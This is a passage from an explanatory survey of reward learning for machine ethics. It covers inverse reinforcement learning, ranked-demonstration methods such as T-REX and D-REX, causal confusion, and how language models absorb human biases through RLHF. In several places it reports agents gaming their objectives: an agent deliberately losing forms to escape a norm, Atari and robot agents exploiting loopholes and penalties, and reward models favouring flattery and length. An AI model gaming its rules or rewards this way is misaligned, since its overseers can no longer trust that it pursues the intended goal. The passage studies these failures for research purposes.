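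IRL had recovered each group's mixture, as the researchers intended. But the participants kept most of their onions to protect their own scores, and an agent working for both cooks would have no reason to do that. If it adopted either group's reward function, it would be about as stingy as the people it had watched.

### A moral part and a private part

We can write the mixture as

reward = moral part + λ × private part

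where λ is the weight that the demonstrator gives to private interests. Someone who chooses well maximises the total, so the choices reveal the total and not which terms belong in which part.

Consider another volunteer, who is less partial than the original one. When he chooses between a friend with need 4 and a stranger with need 6, each gets the parcel half the time. Let w be the weight he puts on a point of need, and f the weight he puts on friendship, with λ already included. The two options must be worth the same to him:

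4w + f = 6w, so f = 2w

Friendship counts for as much as two points of need. But these choices alone don't show that he cares about either, since someone who tossed a coin for every parcel would also split them evenly. We can tell whether he does from his choices between strangers. Suppose he gives 88 of 100 parcels to the needier of two strangers, whose needs are 6 and 4. With β at 1, each point of need is then worth about one unit of reward, and friendship about two.

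Choices between strangers are useful because the demonstrator has no personal stake in them. The food bank could collect more of these choices by asking him to allocate parcels in a town where he knows nobody.

It could also vary the private stake. Suppose friendship counts for two points when the friend will find out who chose her, but only half a point when she won't. A point and a half then depends on her knowing, which looks like a wish for gratitude. The remaining half point is harder to classify. He may enjoy seeing his friends do well, or he may think people owe their friends something.

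His judgements about other people's conduct provide further evidence. Suppose he reviews a colleague's choices between the colleague's friend, with need 4, and a stranger with need 6. In 88 of 100 cases, he says the stranger should get the parcel, just as he would if neither were a friend. He might therefore regard the two points he adds for his own friends as a lapse, though people can be stricter with others than with themselves. A learner that prefers his verdict on the colleague to his own conduct is making a normative assumption.

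A learner can also compare people who have different interests. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) treats a norm as an influence on everyone in a setting and a desire as particular to one person. Suppose two volunteers choose between the same two households, with needs of 6 and 4, and each adds two points for a friend. One volunteer is a friend of the needier household, so she scores them 8 and 4, a gap of four. The other is a friend of the less needy household, so he scores them both 6, a gap of zero. The average gap is two, which is the true difference in need. Averaging would not remove an interest that everyone shares. If every volunteer avoids an estate on the edge of town because it is a long drive, the learner will mistake their reluctance for a norm.

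Even ideal data would show only that friendship counts for two points in the volunteer's choices, so the food bank has to decide whether to set that term to zero in the agent's reward. If it does, the agent will give the parcel to the stranger with need 6 instead of treating the two households as equal. Its reward function will also predict the volunteer's choices less accurately, as intended.

### Searching with a known incentive

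Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write a person's reward in each task as θ + R, where R is the known reward for that task and θ is an unknown part that the person brings to every task. A learner cannot determine θ from a single task, but if it can choose R, it can find θ quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

Suppose the food bank wants to know how much free time would outweigh two points of need for the volunteer, and is sure the answer is less than 32 minutes. It lets him go home 16 minutes early if he gives a parcel to a stranger with need 4 instead of one with need 6. If he accepts, the answer is at most 16 minutes, and the next offer is 8. If he refuses, the next offer is 24. Each offer halves the range, so five offers narrow it to one minute. In general, the number of demonstrations needed to reduce the error to ε grows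 only with log(1/ε).

A learner that can't choose the tasks can propose a plan for each one and let the person correct any plan that falls noticeably short, meaning by more than some threshold ε. Amin and colleagues prove that if the reward has d features, the number of corrections grows no faster than d² log(d/ε).

Both results assume that the person never makes a mistake. One misread form could send the search into the wrong half of the range permanently. A bigger limitation for ethics is that Amin and colleagues' θ includes the person's health and finances as well as moral and legal principles. Their method separates an incentive that the designer controls from everything else the person cares about. For the volunteer, that includes his friends, so if he corrects the agent's plans, he will correct them in their favour.

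### Treating what is left over as ethics

If the designer already knows what a demonstrator privately wants, the learner can subtract it. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that people pursue a known goal but accept penalties for breaking certain rules:

reward = known goal − penalties

These constraints are soft, meaning a person may break one for a good enough reason, as when a driver speeds in an emergency. The learner adjusts the penalties the way other IRL methods adjust weights, raising the penalty for anything the demonstrators avoid more than it predicted.

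The researchers tested the method on small grids. Each straight step deducted 4 points, reaching the goal added 10, and certain squares, moves or colours carried hidden penalties of 50. One move in ten failed and became a random one. They report that their method recovered absolute prohibitions about as well as the best earlier method, which could not handle soft constraints or random failures.

Suppose a delivery driver wants to finish early, and each minute saved is worth one unit to him. He could save ten minutes by leaving an old man's parcel on the step instead of waiting for him to reach the door. He waits 90 times out of 100. If c is the penalty for leaving the parcel and β is 1, then

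90/10 = e^(c − 10), so c = 10 + ln 9, or about 12.2.

The food bank can give an agent this penalty without giving it the driver's wish to get home.

This works only if the designer has listed every private motive, because the learner treats whatever remains as ethics. If the driver waits because the old man tips well, and the tip isn't listed, the learner includes it in the penalty it infers. The choice of known goal matters even more. If the designer enters need as the known goal for the original volunteer, the learner will infer a four-point penalty for passing over a friend and treat her favouritism as a moral rule.

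An earlier system by Noothigattu and colleagues (2019) kept ethics separate from the goal. In the video game Pac-Man, their agent learned when to follow an ethical reward function inferred from demonstrations and when to play for points. The method requires demonstrators who already behave ethically. Glazier and colleagues also object that the system does not extract the constraints, so it cannot transfer them to another setting.

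### Learning each value before its weight

A designer may prefer to list the moral values instead. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts with a list of named values and divides the learning into two steps. In the first, experts compare pairs of behaviours on one value at a time, and the learner fits a reward function for that value. In the second, the learner watches a particular person and infers only the weights that person gives to the values, which make up their value system.

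The experts have to say how much better one behaviour is than another, because the sizes of the differences affect the total. In the paper's example, a route through a city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability still prefers the motorway, which totals −5.4 against −5.6 for the city route.

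One experiment simulated firefighters who balanced professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives even at great risk). The learner used 10,000 comparisons for each value. On test pairs, the learned value functions agreed with the true ones at least 98 per cent of the time, whatever weights the researchers used to combine them. The learner then recovered the firefighters' weights to within 0.002.

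The other experiment used part of Shanghai's road network and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Fuel consumption and travel time tend to be high on the same roads, so different weights can produce the same routes. One simulated driver gave the three values weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the learner inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights reproduced the driver's routes but gave the wrong result for about 5 per cent of random pairs of routes. The food bank would have the same difficulty if the volunteer's friends were always the neediest households, because no choice would then show whether the volunteer was favouring friendship or need.

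The method also assumes that people choose according to their values and consider personal needs and goals only to break ties. The volunteer violates this assumption, because friendship outweighs a whole point of need for him. Suppose the designer lists need and number of children as the values, and the volunteer's friends each have two more children than the strangers he compares them with. The learner will wrongly infer that he values each extra child as much as one point of need. Adding friendship to the list as "loyalty" would correct the fit, but it would also count his favouritism as a value.

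Related work applies the idea to groups. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) sorts people into clusters and looks for a value system for each that represents its members well but differs from the others. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to sequences of decisions and learns the meanings of the values along with the clusters and weights. Clusters can preserve moral disagreements that an average would hide. However, people can also choose alike because they stand to gain from the same outcomes. If five volunteers have friends on the same street, they could form a cluster, and the learner would describe their favouritism as a value system.

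### Choosing demonstrators for their character

The designer could avoid much of this work by finding demonstrators who don't put themselves first. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, take this idea from Aristotle, who thought people acquire practical wisdom through experience. They propose using IRL to learn from moral exemplars, people of outstanding character, whom each culture could select democratically.

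Berberich and Diepold consider using accounts of historical exemplars, such as Plutarch's biographies and religious texts, but conclude that there are probably too few and that the situations differ too much from modern ones. They suggest recording many ordinary people in a standard set of situations instead. These demonstrations would only be as good as the people who gave them, although Berberich and Diepold expect people to behave better when they know they are being recorded.

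Seeamber and Badea (2023), in *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, add two filters. After a panel chooses people of virtuous character, the designers keep only those actions that comply with rules agreed in advance, and a review board then considers the foreseeable consequences. Neither paper reports an experiment. Both proposals assume that the people choosing the demonstrators can recognise virtue, which is hard if they share the demonstrators' failings.

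Filtering can also introduce an error. Suppose the food bank deletes every choice in which the less partial volunteer gave a parcel to a friend over a needier stranger. In the remaining choices, he never gives a parcel to a less needy friend, but he still gives 12 out of 100 to less needy strangers because of ordinary slips. The learner will infer that he is biased against his friends. Deleting every comparison that involves a friend, whatever he chose, would avoid this.

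A volunteer from another town who has no friends among the households would have no friends to favour, so the food bank may not need someone exceptionally selfless. It is also easier to check whether a volunteer has a private interest than whether they would resist acting on it.

### Norms that depend on the past

Arnold and colleagues have another objection to IRL, which would apply even if every demonstrator were virtuous. They argue that ethical judgement also involves intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals, meaning what a person would have done in other circumstances. For example, someone might respond to a patient in pain by calling a nurse or by holding the patient's hand. Both actions can follow the same norm, but a learner that only predicts actions may miss it.

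A learner can use a reward function with named features to answer some counterfactual questions. To find out whether the volunteer would have chosen a household if it had not been a friend's, the learner sets the friendship feature to zero and recalculates. The learner has much less evidence about actions that nobody has demonstrated. If no volunteer has ever sold a parcel, no choice in the record shows why selling one would be wrong. Arnold and colleagues point out that norms exist partly so that people can learn about forbidden actions without trying them.

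They also give a proof about norms that depend on time, using a small environment in which two norms require opposite actions in the same situation, depending on what happened just before. A food bank would have this problem if it had one box of fresh fruit each week and two families had to take turns getting it. Suppose the learner's description of the situation includes both families but not who had the box last week. For any reward based only on the current situation, the action and the situation that follows, some fixed policy is optimal. A fixed policy gives the box to the same family every week, so it breaks the rule half the time. A reward that scored the families equally would make taking turns optimal too, but no better than always favouring one family.

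Adding last week's recipient to the description solves this problem. Arnold and colleagues accept that such additions could work but object that something other than IRL has to decide which parts of the past matter. Ten yes-or-no facts about the past would split each situation into 1,024 versions. If the description included the entire past, no situation would occur twice, and the learner would have nothing to generalise from. The proof therefore doesn't rule out reward inference if someone first decides what the agent should remember.

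Arnold and colleagues prefer a hybrid approach, in which designers write norms explicitly in a logic that can express "always" and "next", and the agent maximises its reward only among the actions that best satisfy those norms. In their example, an agent on a three-by-three grid takes the longer route to a permitted goal, even though a forbidden one is closer. People can explain new norms to such an agent in ordinary language, and a program might infer other norms from behaviour. The food bank could state that the fruit alternates and that friendship never affects who gets a parcel.

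*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that infer explicit norms from conduct. The agents update the probability of each norm separately and assume that other people know the norms and plan to comply with them. This makes learning much easier, but volunteers at the food bank may not plan to comply. Suppose people who accept the rule "the needier household goes first" follow it 95 per cent of the time, and people without the rule choose the needier household half the time. Each breach then divides the odds in favour of the rule by ten, while each compliant choice multiplies them by only 1.9. If volunteers break the rule for their friends in more than about 22 per cent of cases, the learner will eventually conclude that there is no such rule.

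*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a hybrid in which advisers supervise an agent as it learns. The advisers are programs that represent different stakeholders and weigh arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. The paper also proposes remedies for norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms, for example by creating a situation that exempts it from one. Suppose the food bank suspends the need rule whenever a form is missing. An agent that still had the volunteer's friendship term in its reward could gain by deliberately losing forms, so even with explicit norms, designers still have to decide what to do about that term.

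## Using rankings to go beyond the demonstrator

A food bank supervisor who can't say how strongly a volunteer favours households at her desk may still be able to tell her good weeks from her bad ones. Suppose the supervisor reads records of three weeks, each with 100 choices between a household with need 7 waiting outside and one with need 5 at the desk. The volunteer gives the parcel to the needier household 15 times in the first week, 25 times in the second and 35 times in the third. A learner that allows only for random slips will conclude from any of these weeks that she values presence at the desk more than two points of need. But if the supervisor ranks the third week best and the first worst, the learner can look for something that increases with the ranking, and need served does, from 530 units to 550 to 570. An agent that maximises need served will give every parcel to the needier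 household and reach 700 units, well above the volunteer's best week.

This is extrapolation, which means using demonstrations of uneven quality to infer what better behaviour than any of them would look like. The ranking supplies the normative assumption that her choices lacked, because the supervisor has judged that the desk should have less influence. But the learner still has to work out why the better weeks are better and how far to go in the same direction.

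### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Most IRL methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so the agent ends up about as good as the demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), which instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, even if all of them are poor.

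Someone first ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. A neural network then gives each situation a reward, and the method adds these up to get a total R for each demonstration. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −Σ ln( e^R(better) / (e^R(worse) + e^R(better)) )

where the sum runs over ranked pairs. The fraction is the Boltzmann comparison formula with β set to 1. If the better demonstration's total is two units higher, the fraction is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it is two units lower, the pair adds 2.13. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour in ordinary IRL, but here it adds 0.69 for every pair, so any reward that gets the order right does better. Once the network is trained, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise the reward it gives.

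A dozen demonstrations make only 66 pairs, which is very little for training a neural network. T-REX therefore trains on thousands of pairs of short stretches, labelling the stretch from the better demonstration as better. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good demonstration can contain a bad stretch. In most of their video-game tests, Brown and colleagues also chose pairs in which the stretch from the better game started at least as far into its game as the other stretch did. Otherwise, the opening of a good game could be labelled better than the end of a bad one, which could train the learner to treat progress as bad.

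The demonstrators in the main tests were software agents that were still learning, and the researchers ranked their attempts by true score. Three simulated robots had to run forward as fast as possible without falling. On two of them, T-REX clearly beat the best demonstration at every level of demonstrator skill. On the third, a four-legged robot, the learned reward followed the true one less closely, and T-REX did worse than the demonstrator with one of the two sets of demonstrations.

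The other tests used eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations of each and the score hidden from the learner. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of them. These are some of the results:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The largest gain, in Q*bert, is the least convincing because the learned reward predicted true scores poorly. The agent did well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board for points, which no demonstrator had done. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long, close games. In Hero, a longer and more complicated game, the agent failed to score.

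T-REX tolerated some mistakes in the rankings, in up to about 15 per cent of pairs on one of the robots. The researchers also paid people online to watch pairs of Atari demonstrations and pick the better one. They took the most common of six answers for each pair, but these rankings were still only 63 to 88 per cent accurate, depending on the game. T-REX nevertheless beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

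The method also worked when the researchers ranked a learning agent's attempts from earliest to latest. A food bank could rank a new volunteer's weeks the same way, on the assumption that she improves with practice. But if she started out fair and gradually came to favour her friends, this ranking would be backwards.

### Rankings made by adding noise

Ranking demonstrations takes time, and many old records have no rankings. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), which produces the rankings automatically. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then runs the copy many times, replacing different shares of its actions with random ones. The Atari tests used shares of 2, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, with 20 runs at each level. D-REX ranks runs with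 a smaller share of random actions above runs with a larger share, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

The method assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise makes the copy worse. If so, anything that becomes rarer as noise increases is probably something the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and anything that becomes more common is probably something she was avoiding. The learner can ignore anything that stays equally common.

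The copies did get worse almost steadily as noise increased. D-REX agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the best demonstration scored 14 and the agent averaged −9.5. The gains were 77 and 418 per cent on two simulated robots, and the average gain across the Atari games was 39 per cent, excluding Q*bert, where the agent exploited a known loophole.

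Brown and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator:

best possible total − demonstrator's total > feature gap + 2 × reward error / (1 − γ)

All totals use the true reward, with later rewards discounted by γ. The feature gap is the largest difference, for any one feature, between the agent's discounted total and an ideal agent's. The reward error is the learned reward's largest error in any situation.

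Suppose a correct allocation earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and γ is 0.9. A perfect volunteer would total 10, and one who is right 80 per cent of the time would total 8, leaving a shortfall of 2. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.05, the last term is 1, so the agent will beat her as long as the feature gap is below 1. For a volunteer who is right 95 per cent of the time, the shortfall is only 0.5, which is smaller than the last term, so the condition doesn't guarantee any improvement. The method is therefore most reliable when the demonstrator has a lot of room to improve and her errors don't mislead the learner about the reward.

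Rankings also narrow the set of possible rewards. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a boundary. If the comparisons were random, each would remove about half of the remaining weights, and seven would remove 99 per cent. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such random comparisons are infeasible in practice. A few well-chosen ones can still help a lot. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* notes that its method could use comparisons as additional constraints. In the earlier example, the records of two volunteers limited the weight of presence at the desk to between 0 and 2.5. If a supervisor says that a household with need 6 waiting outside should come before one with need 5 at the desk, the weight must be below 1. The agent will then always choose a household with need 7 outside over one with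 need 5 at the desk, a choice the two records had not settled.

### Ratings, fixed records and long tasks

T-REX and D-REX are now mainly starting points for newer methods. Pan and colleagues point out that in more complex tasks performance may not fall steadily as noise is added. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) argues that both methods assume the demonstrations include nearly optimal behaviour. That seems too strong, since the T-REX agent scored 221 on Breakout when the best demonstration scored 32. But the failure on Hero shows that extrapolation can't reliably supply skills that no demonstration contains.

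Comparisons also can't show that both options are bad. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses ratings instead. A person watches one attempt at a time and rates it, for example, as "bad" (0), "neutral" (1) or "good" (2). The paper's method, R4, repeatedly draws one attempt from each rating class, ranks the attempts by predicted reward, and averages the squared differences between these ranks and the ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The actual calculation uses smoothed ranks so that the network can learn from small changes.

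Kharyal and colleagues prove that the rewards that minimize R4's loss are exactly those that put every higher-rated attempt above every lower-rated one. No other loss could narrow this set without further assumptions or the risk of excluding the true reward. The proof assumes that people rate without error and that the true reward is among the candidates. In a study with eight participants and two simulated robots, however, people used between 4 and 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to attempts with similar scores. R4 still led to faster learning and better results than an earlier rating method, and participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

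A supervisor can rate every log "bad", but R4 learns only from differences between classes, so it then learns nothing about what would be good. At least it doesn't infer a wrong direction, and the food bank can see that it has no good logs to learn from.

T-REX and D-REX train the final agent by trial and error, which would be unsuitable for distributing food. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by working entirely from existing records. It learns a reward from a ranked sample with T-REX, uses that reward to score every recorded step, and trains a policy on the scored records. The training also penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones.

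The method's scores on twelve standard collections of simulated robot data total 963 when only 5 per cent of the records are ranked and 960 when all of them are. Using the true reward gives 992, and simple imitation gives 583. The paper's headline comparison is more favourable because it takes the best of several ranking percentages for each collection. The rankings came from true scores, so the results don't show how well the method would work with human judges.

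Another weakness of T-REX is that it compares short stretches of behaviour, which in a long task may show different jobs that can't sensibly be compared. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) adapts D-REX to a simulated game of capture-the-flag between boats. It compares whole games, using one moment in every 40 to save computation. It also checks D-REX's rankings against the game's own score and discards any pair in which the run with less noise scored worse. Under a further rule, the final position of a won game should have a higher reward than any opening position, and the final position of a lost game should have a lower one.

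The resulting reward followed gains and losses during a game much more closely than D-REX's did. Crowley and colleagues also tried their system with real boats on a river, where it won one game, lost one and drew one. But those boats followed a policy copied from human players, so the trials show that the copied policy works on water and don't show whether an agent trained on the learned reward would play better.

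### When less noise means more favouritism

In all these tests, a score defined success, and the demonstrators were worse at the task than they could have been. But someone who favours her friends may be very good at it. A new volunteer, for example, might be less partial than the earlier ones. She picks the needier of two strangers 90 times out of 100 when their needs are 7 and 5. She picks a friend over an equally needy stranger 80 times out of 100, where chance would give 50.

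Suppose D-REX copies her exactly and then adds noise. If a share ε of the copy's choices are random, the friend wins a tie with probability

0.8 × (1 − ε) + 0.5 × ε

so the copy becomes fairer as the noise increases:

| Random choices | Parcels to the needier stranger, out of 100 | Ties won by the friend, out of 100 | Rank given by D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89.2 | 79.4 | best |
| 25% | 80 | 72.5 | second |
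| 50% | 70 | 65 | third |
| 75% | 60 | 57.5 | fourth |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | worst |

The ranking is correct for need but reversed for friends. Both numbers increase towards the top of the table, so the learner gives both a positive weight. An agent that maximises this reward will choose the friend in every tie, whereas the demonstrator did so in 80 per cent of them.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator beats chance. This volunteer does so overall, because she serves more need than a coin toss would, but in ties the coin toss is fairer than she is. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply here either. If the learned reward includes a bonus of 0.3 for friends that the true reward lacks, the last term in the condition is at least 6 when γ is 0.9. In the earlier example, the volunteer who was right 80 per cent of the time fell only 2 short, which is too little to meet the condition.

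SPLASH's check would catch the problem if the food bank had a score for how evenly friends and strangers shared the ties, though to write one it would first have to decide what fairness requires. Runs with less noise would score worse on average, so the method would discard nearly all the pairs. It would have almost nothing left to learn from, but it would no longer learn favouritism.

### Overshooting an even split

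A human supervisor can rank logs in the right order even when none of them shows the behaviour she wants. Suppose she wants friends and strangers to win ties equally often, and she has three logs of 100 ties each, in which friends won 90, 80 and 70. She ranks the log with 70 as the best and the one with 90 as the worst.

Let f be the reward for each tie that a friend wins. The logs then have totals of 90f, 80f and 70f, and the T-REX loss is

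2 × ln(1 + e^(10f)) + ln(1 + e^(20f))

This is 2.08 when f is zero, 0.75 when f is −0.1, and 0.01 when f is −0.5, and it keeps falling as f becomes more negative. With any negative f, the agent maximises its reward by never choosing a friend in a tie. It then chooses the friend in 0 out of 100 ties, which is 50 away from an even split, while the worst log the supervisor read was only 40 away. If each point of need is worth one unit and f falls below −1, the agent will also pass over a friend who is one point needier than the stranger, which harms someone who did nothing wrong.

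Adding a perfect log doesn't solve this. If friends won 50 ties in a fourth log and the supervisor ranks it first, the order still fits the rule "the fewer friends, the better". The supervisor has to rank the perfect log above one that goes too far, such as a log in which friends won 30 ties.

Even that comparison is useless if the learner can only adjust f. It would pull f upwards, but the three original comparisons pull harder in the other direction. The loss would be lowest at a slightly negative f, and the agent would still never choose a friend. The learner also needs a feature that can represent the supervisor's standard, such as the distance between the friends' share of the ties and some ideal share t. Each comparison then shows on which side of a midpoint t lies:

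| Log the supervisor prefers | Log she rejects | What the learner can infer about t |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 | below 75 |
| 50 | 70 | below 60 |
| 50 | 30 | above 40 |
| 50 | 60 | below 55 |
| 50 | 40 | above 45 |

The first two rows are compatible with any ideal from 0 to 60. Adding the third row narrows the range to 40 to 60, and using all five narrows it to 45 to 55.

This standard applies to a whole log. One tie won by a friend is not evidence of favouritism, so comparing single choices or very short stretches would hide the pattern. The agent must also keep count of past ties, for the same reason it had to remember which family last received the fruit.

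Overshooting also happens in language model training. In *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), a student model learns from a teacher model, and a factor sets how far the student moves in the teacher's direction. A factor of 1 trains the student to match the teacher. At 1.25, the student outperformed the teacher in mathematics and programming, but a factor of 1.5 could make training unstable and reduce performance.

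In *RISE* (2026), a model extrapolates from its own earlier progress while a check on its final answers keeps it on course. Without that check, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell to 2.4 per cent, and the answers grew until they reached the length limit. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, but the only check on the food bank's ties is the supervisor's judgement, so she has to see what extrapolating too far looks like.

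### Features that merely accompany quality

The supervisor's three weeks at the start of this section have a similar flaw. The household at the desk always had the lower need, so serving more need always meant giving fewer parcels to people at the desk. A learner could infer that the supervisor dislikes people at the desk. That inference would perfectly predict her rankings of similar weeks, but an agent acting on it might turn away a household with need 7 at the desk in favour of one with need 5 outside. Researchers call this causal confusion, meaning that the learner rewards something that accompanies good behaviour instead of what makes it good.

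In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested for reward misidentification with three simulated robots. They gave the learner every feature it needed and more than 52,000 comparisons, all consistent with a known true reward. They then measured how well the learned reward predicted new comparisons of the same kind, and how often an agent trained on it succeeded.

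| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot failed in the same way as the agent that never chose a friend. Nearly all the attempts in the data brought the spoon towards the patient's mouth from the front. The learner rewarded moving the spoon further in that direction, when it could have rewarded a small distance between spoon and mouth. As a result, the robot carried the food towards the back of the patient's head. Comparisons with attempts that had gone past the mouth would have distinguished the two rewards.

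In the reaching robot's training data, fast movement was slightly correlated with success, so the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing irrelevant features such as joint speed helped a lot in this task, but it didn't help the feeding robot, whose error involved a feature that mattered to the task.

Leaving out a relevant feature also hurt performance. When the learner couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4 per cent of the time. A learner trained on a food bank's logs could fail in the same way if the logs leave out illness.

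Tien and colleagues also found that errors in the comparisons made the agents much worse, even though the learned rewards still predicted new comparisons well. T-REX tolerated 15 per cent errors on one robot, but the same tolerance therefore cannot safely be assumed elsewhere. Tien and colleagues tried penalising the agent for entering situations unlike those in the training data, but it found ways to exploit the penalty and did even worse. TROFI's penalty for departing from recorded actions worked better on its own tests, but those tests used only true rankings.

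Language models have similar problems. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites evidence that reward models favour keywords, flattery and length regardless of an answer's quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes separating these features from those that affect quality, so that changing an answer's length or style alone would not change its reward.

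Differences between judges can also confound what a learner infers from rankings. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines data in which people with different aims also wrote different kinds of prompt. If a strict supervisor reviews only the logs from town and a lenient one only those from the villages, a learner can't easily tell how the strict one would judge the village logs.

Asking the judge for a reason can help. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a learner to prefer robots that picked up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in training. When they swapped the colours, the accuracy of a learner that worked from images fell from 83 per cent to 17 per cent. Training on four tasks, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the others, raised this to 53 per cent. Adding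 the reason "the cube is larger" to the comparisons raised it to 96 per cent.

The method splits the learner's internal description of each attempt into a part that matches the judge's stated reason and a part that doesn't, and trains the learner to explain the preference using the matching part. Judges may not have to explain every choice. In a version without images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons raised post-swap accuracy from 54 to 78 per cent.

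A program generated the reasons in these experiments, and they were always accurate. Hwang and colleagues warn that real ones may be unreliable or expensive. The wording of a reason also matters in ethics. A learner given the reason "friends won too many ties" could still end up excluding friends altogether, because that wording, unlike "the split should be even", doesn't specify where to stop.

### Choosing the judge and the comparisons

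The person who ranks the logs must apply a better standard than the demonstrator followed. If the supervisor also favours her friends and ranks a log in which they won 80 ties above one in which they won 50, T-REX will learn her favouritism and the agent will choose friends every time. A majority vote among several supervisors won't help if they share the preference.

People often find it easier to recognise a fair week than to produce one. The less partial volunteer in the previous section, for example, was stricter when judging his colleague's choices than when making his own. So the food bank could have volunteers rank each other's logs, provided that they don't have the same friends.

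The food bank could also hide from the judge which households are friends, and ask for a ranking by need alone. If the friends' share of the parcels varies independently of the need served, the learner will give friendship a weight close to zero, because it has no effect on the ranking. The food bank can then set the weight to exactly zero and have the agent break ties at random.

The comparisons also have to include conduct on both sides of the target. Real records may contain no examples of bias against friends, since few volunteers go out of their way to avoid helping them. The food bank can make up the missing logs and show the supervisor one in which friends won 30 ties and another in which they won none. Invented logs don't deprive any family of a parcel, and the supervisor's answers show the learner at what point avoiding favoritism becomes unfair to friends.

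## How trained models copy human moral failings

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human text. Developers then fine-tune it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes it towards answers that people prefer. The text and the preferences both come from people who favour their own side and ignore problems, so a model can pick up these failings at either stage.

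### How a common failing becomes a rule

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text accurately, whether or not the conduct described is good. Suppose 80 out of 100 stories about food banks describe a volunteer who serves whoever is at the desk. A model that predicts well will continue a new story that way about 80 per cent of the time. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the patterns of word use that recur most often in their training data. If a user asks what a volunteer should do, the model may draw on the same patterns and present common conduct as good.

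People also write about misconduct to condemn it, and a model trained on a thousand complaints about queue-jumping can learn that queue-jumping is wrong. Models are most likely to copy failings that few people complain about, such as a volunteer never thinking to send a parcel.

Approval provides another route. Horter and colleagues, whose method gives suspect judgements less weight, warn that a reward model absorbs its judges' biases and that the language model may then reproduce or even amplify them. Amplification needs no further human error. Suppose raters choose between two equally good pieces of advice, one to step in and one to do nothing, and pick "do nothing" 60 per cent of the time. With β at 1, the reward model learns a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in favour of doing nothing. Fine-tuning usually raises the reward while penalising the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour.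 If τ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy satisfies

odds of "do nothing" after training = odds before training × e^(gap/τ)

For a model that started out evenly split, the result depends heavily on τ:

| Strength of the penalty τ | How often the trained model advises doing nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

The reward model has measured the raters' lean correctly in all three rows. With a weaker penalty, the trained model follows the same mild lean almost every time, and hiring more raters with that lean would not change the table. Horter and colleagues also point out that people use mental shortcuts to save time, whereas a model doesn't face the same limits. A model can therefore learn these shortcuts without needing them to save time.

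### A preference for doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act. Psychologists have documented it in people for decades. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct for the same bias.

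In their first study, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample considered 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a rule.

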